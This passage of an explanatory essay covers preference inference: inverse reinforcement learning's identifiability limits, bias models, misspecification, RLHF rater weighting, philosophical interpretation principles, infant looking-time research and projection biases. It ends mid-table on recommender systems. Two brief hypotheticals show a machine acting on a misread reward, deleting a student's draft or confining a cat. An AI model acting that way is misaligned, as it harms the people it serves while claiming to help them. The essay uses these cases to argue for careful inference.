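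Armstrong and Mindermann prove only some of this. They call their general claims about simplicity "semi-formal" because the claims depend on a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no settled definition. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. They therefore prove a conditional version. If the steps that build the degenerate and reversed pairs take at most some small number of bits in a given language, then the degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit, and the reversed pair is about as complex as the original. They argue informally that ordinary languages meet this condition, since the steps are operations such as adding a minus sign or finding the largest number in a list.

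The claim that a sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture. The main argument for it is that a sensible pair has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the size of that effect for each product. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A program for a sensible pair would have to include answers to all such questions, which the policy doesn't contain.

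The conditional theorem is weaker than it may look. The usual way to favour simple explanations halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit, so a reversed pair that needed 20 more bits would get about a millionth of the original's weight. But the number of extra bits depends on the language, and where "pick the lowest" is as short to write as "pick the highest", the reversal may add none. Also, if the conjecture is right and a sensible pair is thousands of bits longer than the degenerate ones, this weighting would almost rule out the sensible pair.

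Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. One could penalise slow programs, but a planner that ignores the reward runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it would allow others that use one degenerate pair in some situations and a different one in the rest.

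### Naming the mistake in advance

An observer who knows what kind of mistake a person makes can allow for it. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and temptation in a computer model of people walking to lunch.

Alice sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian café. The route passes a donut shop, and she goes in. Her walk makes little sense if she always wanted a donut, because another branch of the same shop was nearer. It also makes little sense if she wanted the café all along.

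The model explains Alice's walk by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly at first and more slowly as the delay grows. In a simple version, a reward d minutes away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Suppose a donut is worth 10 to Alice and lunch at the café is worth 20. When she sets off, the donut shop on her route is 5 minutes away and the café is 7. The donut counts for 10/6, or about 1.7, and the café for 20/8, or 2.5, so she heads for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut counts for its full 10, while the café is still 2 minutes away and counts for about 6.7.

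Alice is "naive" because she doesn't foresee that she will give in. Beth has the same tastes but is "sophisticated". She knows that she would end up with a donut on the short route, which is worth 1.7 to her now, so she takes an 8-minute route that avoids the shop and gets her to the café, which is worth 20/9, or about 2.2.

An observer who knows how Alice discounts can infer from her detour how much she values the café. If a donut is worth 10, the café must be worth more than 13.3, because she preferred it when she set off, and less than 30, because she gave in to the donut at the door. The researchers' program inferred her preferences without knowing how strongly she discounts. It compared many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and random noise, and gave more weight to those that made the observed walk likely.

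In another test, the agent went to the donut shop on two walks and took the long route to the café on a third. A model that leaves out temptation would imply that the agent prefers donuts. The researchers' model gave a 59 per cent chance that the agent preferred the café. When they asked 50 people, 27 (54 per cent) said the café. The researchers take this as support for the model, but the result is too close to half to show that most people reason this way.

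Evans and colleagues used human judgements as the standard because they had no way to check the true preferences of an imaginary walker. They acknowledge that the field needs other standards. If people share a mistaken idea about temptation, a model that matches their judgements will reproduce the mistake.

Inferring the wrong kind of mistake can do as much harm as assuming the agent makes none. Suppose a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but works through several nights and still misses the deadline. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, point out that she probably underestimated the work. An observer who attributed her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing at night. A machine that believed this might delete her draft so that she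 could enjoy writing it again.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn a person's biases without anyone naming them first. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they had to add assumptions. They first assumed that the person plans the same way across similar tasks. This was not enough, because someone who always minimises the opposite reward also plans the same way every time. So they also assumed either that the machine knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person plans almost perfectly.

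They tested both on simulated walkers in small mazes, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some walkers planned perfectly. Others gave in to temptation, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a version that chose with random noise, for a total of twelve. A neural network served as the planner, and they adjusted it until its moves matched the walkers'. They then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred reward function.

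| How the machine treated the walkers' planning | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy but otherwise good planning | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

The last row is close to what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without a starting point, the machine learned almost nothing about what the walkers wanted, yet it predicted their moves better than the others did. When the walls of the maze changed, it predicted 72 per cent of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the machine that had started from a perfect planner. An engineer who chose between these two machines by their predictions would have picked the one that was nearly useless for finding out what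 the walkers wanted.

Learning the biases introduced errors, because the neural network was only an approximate planner. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact method that treated the walkers as perfect planners. It beat both learning methods for all six types of walker without random noise, including those with biases, because in these mazes it was often enough to work out which square a walker was trying to reach. But for two of the noisy types, the exact method collected less than 9 per cent of the reward.

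The experiment did not involve real people, and its first assumption is doubtful for them. Someone may plan a budget carefully and still underestimate every piece of writing.

The other obvious remedy is to consider only planners that are nearly rational. This excludes the infant that minimises its reward and the one that ignores it, but not the pair in which the agent gets a reward of 1 whatever it does, which resembles the cat's habit reward in the previous section. To exclude that pair, the observer also has to restrict the rewards. Shah and colleagues did so by allowing rewards only for being on a square, not for moves.

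Even with that restriction, the assumption that people plan nearly rationally fits some people better than others. It is reasonable for a driver on a familiar road, but an observer who applies it to the smoker has to conclude that she wants to smoke.

### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly the errors grow. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models can tolerate. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates none, but one that assumes noisy choices, such as Boltzmann rationality (where better actions are exponentially more likely), still identifies the best policy as long as the agent takes the best action more often than any other in every situation.

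That covers people who slip now and then, but not the smoker, whose usual action is the one she regrets. It also guarantees only that the observer will identify the best policy. To rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about the amount of noise. That mistake doesn't change the ranking because it only makes every preference look stronger or weaker than it is.

Mistakes about the discount factor can do much more damage. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the same researchers measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in the opposite order. They proved that, for some reward functions, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can produce a distance of about 0.5. The same is true of errors about what each action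 leads to.

For example, suppose the observer assumes that the cat from the previous section has a discount factor of 0.89, when it is really 0.9. Because of potential shaping, one reward function that fits the cat's behaviour perfectly under that assumption gives it 890 for going out, −109 for each further minute in the garden, −999 for coming in and 0 for staying in the kitchen. With a discount factor of 0.89, the later losses from staying outside add up to about 882, so going out for good is worth 8. With the cat's real discount factor, the losses add up to about 981, so it is worth −91. A machine that used this reward function with the correct discount factor would keep the cat in the kitchen.

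Nobody would seriously propose that reward function for a cat. An observer who allowed only rewards for being in a place would value a minute in the garden at 1.01 instead of 1, which is a harmless error. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards could avoid some of their worst results, provided that the true reward is still allowed, but an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether it is.

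They also proved that a tiny change in the observed behaviour can produce a large error. For example, a cat that barely prefers the garden might choose it 50.1 per cent of the time, and one that barely prefers the kitchen might choose the garden 49.9 per cent of the time. The distance between their reward functions is 1, the largest possible, because the scale doesn't measure how much each cat cares. Mistaking one cat's preference for the other's would make almost no difference to either cat.

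These results concern what an observer can guarantee, so they don't predict how large a typical error will be. The biased walkers in the mazes were a milder case, since the exact method was wrong about how they planned but still found most of the reward. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting, which led Alice into the donut shop.

### Recent work on mistaken people

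Some decisions look like mistakes only because the observer lacks information the agent had. A doctor may choose an unusual treatment because of how a patient looks, which nobody wrote down. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make an expert's decisions look optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible explanation. But the method assumes that the expert chose well, and a bad decision could also look sensible after a small change to the record.

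Other researchers study people who are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers "no-regret" learners, whose average loss from not choosing better shrinks towards zero over time. Their behaviour generally reveals only their preferred action in each situation, because they may stop trying the others before showing how they rank them. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can learn more. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026), the observer watches someone choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. A wrong assumption about the learner's initial beliefs caused the largest errors early on, and these generally shrank as the learner gained experience.

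*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the approach to people who plan using only the parts of a scene they notice. A driver who cuts in front of a cyclist may not have seen him, but an observer who assumes the driver noticed everything might think she didn't care about his safety.

Mistakes can also make preferences easier to see. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who can go for either of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so an observer can't tell which one it is. An over-optimistic person ignores the danger and goes for the one she likes better. This helps only an observer who already knows she is over-optimistic.

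Uncertainty can similarly help reveal preferences. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever she thinks the chance of disease is at least 20 per cent. If she weighs the risks correctly, she must consider a missed case four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Her decisions about patients who are obviously ill or obviously well would not reveal this. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) gives conditions under which an observer can recover such a trade-off exactly, even from someone who doesn't decide optimally.

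This problem arises in practice when companies train AI models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and developers use their judgements to train it. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), researchers commonly allow for differences between raters by giving each one a rationality parameter, a number for how closely their choices follow the reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes giving less weight to judgements made when the rater was probably thinking less rationally.

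Such adjustments can change the outcome considerably. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent raters and found that the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They argue that many ratings don't express a preference, because people often make up an opinion when asked for one. That may be true, but inconsistent raters could also be people who find a question hard and care about both sides of it, in which case removing them would discard real preferences.

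### What we know about how minds work

One could object that the degenerate pairs were never serious candidates, because they ignore what we know about minds. Hardly anyone who watches an infant wonders whether it is trying to get as little reward as possible, and animals that consistently worked against their own interests would probably not survive long. A planner that ignored every reward would need a separate instruction for every situation, and brains don't seem to work like that.

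Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example supports part of this objection. A player has a very strong hand that only one possible hand could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting confidently. Instead of giving up, she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the one better hand. Her action is the same either way, but her reasoning is different, so someone who could see that reasoning could tell what she wanted.

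But an observer would have to know what each step meant. In a computer program, a variable called "chance of winning" might not track the chance of winning, and brain cells have no labels. Armstrong and Mindermann add that we could learn more about a real player by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but that we would already be relying on many assumptions about how people behave.

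The researchers also discuss theories in which human biases are sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited time and energy, given the environments our ancestors lived in. An observer could use these theories to decide which planners to expect. But to infer preferences from them, the observer has to assume that people want roughly what would help them pass on their genes, which the researchers say is certainly false. People who use contraception are a counterexample.

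We do have good reasons to dismiss the idea that an infant minimises its reward, as the objection says, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't claim otherwise. They argue that those reasons don't come from the infant's behaviour. Some are facts about brains and evolution, which scientists can check. Others are what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, and facts about brains can't replace them all. Suppose a scientist traced both the craving that makes the smoker light a cigarette and the regret that follows. The scientist could describe each in full and still not know which one to count as her preference.

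## How observers' assumptions and values enter the inference

Behaviour alone can't show whether a smoker prefers her cigarettes or her health, so an observer has to add an assumption. Some philosophers argue that this assumption should come largely from the observer's own beliefs and values. Psychologists who study how people judge one another have usually treated relying on one's own views in this way as a mistake.

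### Making sense of a stranger

A traveller who hears a stranger say the same word whenever it starts to rain will probably decide that the word means "rain", but this assumes that the stranger can tell when it is raining. Without that assumption, the word could mean "sunshine" and the stranger could be wrong about the weather every time. The philosopher Donald Davidson concluded that an interpreter must start by assuming that the other person is mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. Philosophers call this the principle of charity.

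Davidson applied it to values as well as beliefs. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, quotes him as seeking a theory that finds the other person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", all by the interpreter's own standards. Lewis then posed a more general problem. He imagined an observer who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and the workings of his body, and asked how those facts settle what Karl believes, desires and means. He proposed six constraints on the answer:

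| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, in our opinion |
| Rationalization | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | Karl and the people he talks to try to say what is true in their language |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
| Manifestation | What Karl could be brought to say normally expresses what he believes |
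| Triangle | Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

An infant that can't talk leaves the observer with only charity and rationalization.

In its crude form, the principle of charity gives Karl the same beliefs and desires as the observer. Lewis preferred a version that allows for Karl's different life. In this version, the observer assumes that Karl learns from evidence in roughly the same way, so Karl's beliefs are the ones the observer would have formed from Karl's evidence. The observer also assumes that they share roughly the same basic values, so their desires differ mainly because their beliefs do. Lewis said "roughly" because upbringing can change values too, as when someone learns to like raw eel.

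One could object that what Karl ought to believe and desire is then only our opinion. Lewis replied by asking whether we would do better to go by an opinion we don't hold. That is a good answer to anyone who hopes to interpret Karl without a point of view. But an observer has many opinions, and can choose to rely more on those about how infants learn than on those about how people should share cookies.

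Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity as a rival to charity in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). Under this principle, an interpreter assumes that the other person's beliefs and desires relate to each other and to the world in much the way ours do. In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him isn't a philosopher and is drinking water from a martini glass. In the garden, where Paul can't see him, a philosopher is drinking the party's only martini. An interpreter who applied charity crudely would take Paul to mean the man in the garden, because that makes his remark true. Under the principle of humanity, the interpreter would conclude that Paul had made an understandable mistake about the man in front of him, which is surely right.

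### What each principle says about the infant

Rationalization does little to separate an infant that likes the unequal scene from one that is surprised by it. Lewis spelled out the constraint as maximising expected utility, so looking must be the infant's best option given its beliefs and desires. An infant that enjoys the scene has a reason to watch, and so does one that wants to find out why the experimenter shared so oddly. The constraint does exclude the previous section's imaginary infant that always tries to get as little reward as possible, so, like what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, it rules out some explanations of the behaviour.

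Charity and humanity can say more, because they bear on what the infant expected. Suppose the observer believes, correctly, that people usually share equally. The infant's expectation then depends on the principle and on what the infant has seen at home:

| What the infant has seen at home | Crude charity | Lewis's version, or humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same | It expects equal sharing | It expects equal sharing |
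| An older brother gets everything | It expects equal sharing | It expects unequal sharing |
| Almost no sharing of any kind | It expects equal sharing | It has no firm expectation |

If surprise lengthens looking, an observer who relies on crude charity can explain the long look at the unequal scene as surprise in all three homes. An observer who uses Lewis's version or Grandy's can explain it that way only in the first, and must find another reason, such as enjoyment or alarm, why the infant with the greedy brother looked longer. A Swedish observer who relied on crude charity would assume that the Samburu infants in Meristo and Zeidler's study expected equal sharing, and would then have to explain why they looked longer at equal sharing.

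Lewis and Grandy could still disagree about what the infant wants. If adults value fairness for its own sake, Lewis's version gives us some reason to think that the infant does too, unless its upbringing suggests otherwise. But if they value it only because they have learned that people who are left out cause trouble, an infant that hasn't learned this need not care. Under Grandy's principle, we assume that the infant has a similar pattern of beliefs and desires to ours, but not that it shares our basic values. We could more easily accept that it cares about cookies and not about who gets them, since we can understand how a nine-month-old might come to be like that.

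Neither philosopher was designing a laboratory method. Lewis said he was asking what makes it true that Karl has certain beliefs and desires, not how anyone could find out. He also wanted the constraints to contain only common-sense platitudes, and it is common sense that people stare both at what they enjoy and at what puzzles them. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he added that he had posed the problem too individualistically, since Karl isn't the only one of his kind. That helps with infants, because experiments on how other infants react to floating boxes can help us interpret the infant we are watching.

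Lewis accepted that sometimes no set of beliefs and desires satisfies every constraint perfectly, and gave a compulsive thief's confused desires as a possible example. The smoker is probably another. But he refused to believe that two very different sets could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints.

### From the choice of hypothesis to the name of the result

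Researchers' values can enter an experiment as early as the choice of what to test. For example, studies of fairness in infants have mostly tested whether infants expect equal sharing, and much less often whether they enjoy seeing one puppet get everything.

Margoni and colleagues acknowledge that their review of the violation-of-expectation method is not neutral between theories. They favour "conceptual" interpretations, which credit infants with an expectation, over "non-conceptual" ones, such as familiarity preferences and perceptual biases. An infant that looks longer because it enjoys inequality fits neither category well, since enjoyment isn't an expectation but the infant could still fully understand what happened. Even a careful researcher could rule out every non-conceptual explanation they list without considering that the infant enjoyed what it saw.

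A 1987 experiment by Baillargeon and Graber, which Margoni and colleagues describe, used a control that tests the surprise reading more directly. Infants of five and a half months watched a toy rabbit pass behind a screen with a window in its upper half. They looked longer when a tall rabbit did not appear in the window than when a short one did not. Other infants first saw two tall rabbits standing on either side of the screen, which suggested that the trick used two rabbits, and they then looked equally at both events. If the infants had looked longer because they liked the tall-rabbit event, this hint should have made little difference.

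Such a hint would be harder to give in the sharing scene. Showing that the penguin without cookies had already eaten two would make the division less surprising, but also fairer, so infants who had been staring out of disapproval might lose interest too.

Researchers' values can also affect which looking-time results they count as support. Meristo and Surian reported the opposite pattern to the one the method predicts, and then looked for a moral explanation that fitted it. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* notes that infants have looked longer at consistent social interactions in some studies and at inconsistent ones in others. A researcher who already believes that infants care about fairness can therefore interpret a long look at unfairness as surprise and a long look at fairness as approval.

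Counting a difference in either direction as support makes it easier to find support by chance. If infants had no reaction, a standard significance test would find a difference in one particular direction 2.5 per cent of the time, and in either direction 5 per cent of the time. Over three independent experiments, the chance of at least one such result is about 7 per cent if the direction is fixed and 14 per cent if either direction counts.

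A researcher's name for a result can add a moral claim that the experiment did not test. In *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, eight-month-olds saw one character attack another. In the test that followed, looking at a character could make a stone fall on it. The infants looked at the aggressor more often than they had before, and the researchers described this as an apparent intent to punish.

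The researchers ran three control experiments to rule out the possibilities that infants preferred looking at the aggressor anyway, expected something to hit it, or saw the original attack as an unpleasant collision between objects. They then successfully repeated the main experiment. Looks at the aggressor tended to increase more in the main experiments than in the controls, except in the control for unpleasant collisions. That control matters most to whether "punishment" is the right word, because one can't punish an object for bumping into something.

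The result is still interesting because looking had a consequence, so it may express a wish more directly than ordinary looking does. A more cautious description is that infants looked more at an aggressor when looking made a stone fall on it. They may have wanted the aggressor to suffer for what it did, or they may have enjoyed seeing the stone hit that character, without any idea of wrongdoing.

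The two sides in the dispute over helpers and hinderers also describe the same behaviour, an infant reaching for the helper, in different terms. Hamlin's group described infants who did this as evaluating the helper, while Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, described such choices as associations with the climber's bouncing.

### Should researchers use words as other people do?

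Tafreshi, Thompson and Racine (2014), in *An analysis of the conceptual foundations of the infant preferential looking paradigm*, compared how researchers use "expectation", "surprise", "preference", "belief" and "moral judgment" with the everyday use of these words. They concluded that researchers are too eager to infer belief and morality from infants' looking behaviour. They think researchers have a responsibility to use such words in their everyday sense, and fail to do so when they base claims about early morality on looking times.

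Readers could easily misunderstand these terms. A parent who hears that an infant has a "visual preference" for stripes will naturally think that the infant likes them. "Expect" is more misleading, because in ordinary English it can mean either predict or demand. A teacher who expects her pupils to share may be predicting that they will or telling them that they must. Someone who reads that infants "expect fairness" can mistake a prediction for a demand without noticing, although the experiment was only about predictions.

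"Surprise" usually suggests a feeling, perhaps with raised eyebrows. Bremner and Dunn point out that researchers commonly describe infants as surprised by an impossible event when they have measured only how long the infants looked. They suggest that any incongruity may lengthen looking, for various reasons, and that some incongruities may also amuse the infant.

In a reply titled *Definitions and Developmental Processes in Research on Infant Morality*, Dahl (2014) questioned whether researchers have to follow everyday usage and thought it more important that they explicitly define words such as "morality" and "innate". He shared the concern about crediting infants with judgments too quickly, and wanted researchers to study what comes before and after the abilities that looking-time experiments reveal. Dahl and Killen (2018), in *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality in Infancy*,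 repeated the call for an explicit definition of morality.

Readers need a definition of "innate" to know which claim to test. According to Scarf and colleagues, Hamlin's group concluded that the ability to evaluate others is innate. Many people would take that to mean that infants have it at birth, but the psychologist Paul Bloom has used the word for anything a child doesn't acquire by extracting information from its surroundings. Six-month-olds could have an ability that is innate in Bloom's sense but was absent at birth.

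Dahl seems right that researchers don't have to follow everyday usage, since physicists do well enough with a technical meaning of "work". But moral words are easier to misunderstand, because parents and journalists often see them without the researchers' definitions and may read them as claims about whether babies are good. A researcher who can say "looked longer at" therefore has little reason to say "condemned".

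### Adults who see themselves in others

In 1977 the Stanford psychologists Ross, Greene and House studied how people's own choices affect their judgments of others. For *The “False Consensus Effect”*, they gave each of 320 students one of four stories that ended in a choice. In one, a man asks a shopper what she likes about a supermarket, then reveals that he has filmed her answer and wants to use it in an advertisement. Students who said they would let him use the film estimated that 75.6 per cent of their peers would too. Students who said they would refuse estimated that 57.3 per cent of their peers would agree. Responses to the other three stories followed the same pattern.

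The researchers also gave 80 students a questionnaire about their habits, tastes and expectations. On 32 of 34 usable questions, students who put themselves in a category thought it was more common than other students did. For example, students who preferred brown bread to white estimated that 52.5 per cent of students preferred brown, while those who preferred white estimated 37.4 per cent.

To find out whether this happened with real choices, the researchers asked another 80 students to walk around the campus for half an hour wearing a large sign that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Forty-eight (60 per cent) agreed and 32 refused. On average, those who agreed estimated that 62.2 per cent of students would do so, which was nearly right, and those who refused estimated 33.0 per cent. Those who agreed were less accurate about "Repent". They estimated 63.5 per cent and the refusers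 estimated 23.3 per cent, but half of the students asked to wear that sign agreed.

The students then judged the personalities of two people who had supposedly taken part earlier, one who had worn the sign and one who had refused. Students who had refused drew stronger conclusions about the wearer than about the other refuser (average scores of 139.7 and 106.8 on a combined scale). Those who had worn the sign drew slightly stronger conclusions about the refuser than about the other wearer (125.3 and 120.1). People seem to treat behaviour like their own as a normal response to the situation, and different behaviour as a sign of what someone is like.

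This could easily affect how adults interpret infants. An adult who would be surprised by an unequal division may see surprise as the normal reaction and a preference for inequality as a peculiarity of the infant. But Ross and colleagues studied students judging other students, so their results don't show how strongly psychologists project their own reactions onto infants.

Later research has repeatedly confirmed the basic effect. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, in *False Consensus Effect*, report that a 1985 analysis of 115 tests found a moderate effect on average. They also describe a 2024 study of journalists and lobbyists, whose impressions of public opinion systematically resembled their own views even though they observe the public for a living.

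Passing bodily states can have a similar effect. In Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003), *Social projection of transient drive states*, people at a gym thought about hikers lost without food or water. Those who had just exercised, and so were thirsty, expected thirst to trouble the hikers more than those who had not yet exercised did. Both groups were judging the same hikers, so at least one group must have been wrong. It may have been the group that wasn't thirsty, since people often underestimate how unpleasant thirst is when they don't feel it.

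Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Projection of visceral needs*, found that people projected more when the researchers made them thirsty and left them that way. Similarity also matters. Bownds (2012), in *we dont project our visceral states*, summarises experiments in which people who were outdoors in winter overestimated how much the cold bothered others, and people who had eaten salty snacks without water overestimated others' thirst. Both effects disappeared when the other person held opposing political views. Politics has little to do with thirst, so people may just have stopped using potentially useful evidence from their own bodies, rather than judged their opponents more accurately.

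### When your own case is good evidence

In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes re-examined the results from Stanford and argued that the students may have reasoned well. Suppose two people each draw one chip from an urn containing an unknown mixture of blue and red chips. If every mixture was equally likely beforehand, the person who draws blue should estimate that two-thirds of the chips are blue, and the person who draws red should estimate one-third. Their estimates differ by 33 percentage points, although neither has made a mistake.

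A student's own decision about the sign is a sample of one from the student population. Common behaviour is more likely to turn up in any one person, so seeing it in one person, including oneself, is evidence that it is common. Dawes (1999) complained that even professional researchers overlook this. If the students had known nothing else about their peers, estimates of 67 and 33 per cent would have been reasonable, and their average estimates were 62.2 and 33.0 per cent.

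Someone who also knows what other people chose should rely much less on their own case. With the same starting assumption, the gap between a person who would make a choice and one who wouldn't should be:

gap = 1 / (n + 3)

where n is the number of other people whose choices they both know. With no other information the gap is a third, or 33 points. With 20 other people it is only about 4 points.

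Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, accepted that some projection is sound. Most people are in the majority on most questions, so assuming that others agree with you tends to improve your guesses about them. In one of their examples, actors A and B each appeal to 70 per cent of filmgoers, and actors C and D each appeal to 30 per cent. If these tastes are independent, ranking the actors' popularity by one's own tastes would favour the more popular pair for 65 per cent of people and the less popular pair for only 8 per cent.

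But they found that people project more than this justifies. They asked 122 students whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test, and later how many adults in general would agree. For every statement, students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who disagreed. Neither warning students about the bias nor showing them the correct figure after each guess reliably reduced it. In another experiment, students still relied too much on their own answers after learning that 20 randomly chosen people had all answered the same way.

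Dawes's argument therefore supports using yourself as evidence when you have no reason to think you differ from the people you are judging and you give your own case no more weight than anyone else's. A parent guessing how other parents will react to a new school rule may meet both conditions. An adult guessing how a nine-month-old feels about cookies meets neither very well, because the adult has had decades to learn about fairness and can consult experiments on hundreds of infants instead of relying on their own reaction.

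### What hens like to stand on

People have made similar guesses about farm animals, and sometimes the animals' choices have shown that they were wrong. In 1965 a British government committee on farm animal welfare, led by the zoologist Roger Brambell, recommended replacing the thin hexagonal wire floors of some hen cages with heavier rectangular mesh. A person who imagined standing barefoot on the thin wire would probably have agreed. But when Hughes and Black let hens choose between different floors in 1973, the birds preferred the thin wire. A likely reason is that it supports a hen's foot at more points.

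The experiment compared only cage floors, so it corrected a mistake about floors but could not show that hens liked living in cages. In experiments published in 1977, Marian Dawkins gave hens a choice between a cage and an outdoor run. Hens that had lived in cages tended to choose the cage at first, but came to prefer the run once they had experience of it. An observer who stopped after the first few choices would have mistaken familiarity for a lasting preference.

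### Safeguards and their limits

Warnings don't stop people from projecting, so researchers need procedures that work even when they can't notice it in themselves. They can register a prediction before collecting data, as Tan and Hamlin did. This stops them from changing whether longer or shorter looking counts as support, but it doesn't establish what a longer look means. A more useful registration would also state which result would count against surprise as the interpretation, for example in a control condition that gives infants an explanation for the event.

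In blind coding, the person who times the infant's looking doesn't know which event the infant is watching, so hoping for a longer look at the unfair scene can't affect when they stop the timer. Laboratories often ask parents to close their eyes, in case the infant reacts to a parent's reaction. Neither precaution prevents bias once the researchers know which scene was which and interpret the looking times. They could reduce that bias by writing down beforehand what they would conclude from each possible result.

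Researchers who disagree can catch assumptions that those who agree miss. In a dispute over whether infants understand other people's beliefs, Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues (2018) called for rival teams to design large joint studies in advance instead of inventing explanations for conflicting results afterwards. They also objected to treating earlier positive results as more trustworthy simply because they came first.

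Combining observers works best when their biases differ. The research blog Data Colada describes people who guessed what others had bought at a grocery shop. Individual guesses were poor and leaned towards what the guesser had bought, but the average guesses correlated at .95 with the truth, because buyers and non-buyers erred in opposite directions. If psychologists all regard equal sharing as normal, their errors would not cancel out in this way. Researchers who disagree can also neglect the same possibility, as Paulus does with liking and as Stahl and Kibbe (2022) do too.

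Researchers can also state their assumption and report how wrong it could be before the conclusion changes. In Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues' experiment with lively penguins, infants looked about 9 seconds longer at the unequal division. Suppose that surprise and liking both lengthen looking and that dislike shortens it. If a reader accepts that liking or dislike could add or subtract up to 5 seconds, surprise must account for between 4 and 14 seconds. The conclusion that infants expected equal sharing still holds, and would fail only if liking could account for all 9 seconds.

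A claim about what infants like fails the same check. If surprise could account for anywhere from 4 to 14 seconds of looking, liking could account for anywhere from 5 to minus 5, so the infants may have liked the unequal division, disliked it or not cared. The 5 seconds is also a judgement. A researcher who finds it absurd that a baby could enjoy unfairness will choose a smaller number, but a reader who disagrees can redo the sum.

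## Preference inference by AI systems and about them

A social media company can time how long every user looks at every post, which gives it far more looking times than any infant research laboratory has. It uses them to guess what people want to see next. Researchers have also begun to study what AI systems choose, to try to work out whether the systems want anything.

### From watch time to wants

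A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts or videos a user sees. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes how Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of response to each tweet, including whether the user would reply, retweet it or linger on it for at least two minutes. TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

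Suppose a much simplified system gives 1 point for a like and 10 for a two-minute look. A friend's holiday photo has a 30 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a two-minute look, so it scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A graph about a disease outbreak has a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 6 per cent chance of a two-minute look, so it scores 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65 and goes first.

The user may linger on the graph because it interests her, because it frightens her, because she is struggling to understand it, or because she usually reads everything to the end. Giving a two-minute look 10 points relies on the linking assumption that it reflects the same amount of wanting whatever caused it. The company can easily check whether it predicts long looks accurately, but that doesn't show whether 10 is the right number of points.

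### Longer sessions and happier users

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a company that cares only about its users' welfare but sees only how long they stay. Each user has both considered and impulsive preferences. After each video, there is a probability q that the user would, on reflection, still benefit from watching more. There is also a probability p that the video triggers an impulse to watch another, and the user then continues without thinking. The paper calls a video's tendency to trigger this impulse "moreishness", as with a bowl of crisps.

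A session therefore has a part that the user wanted and an overrun that lasts until a video fails to set off the impulse. If v is the average value of a video during the first part, and W is what the user could have gained by doing something else instead, then:

average number of videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3 and W is 1. The company tries two ways of improving on its original videos:

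| Videos | q | p | Average number watched | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
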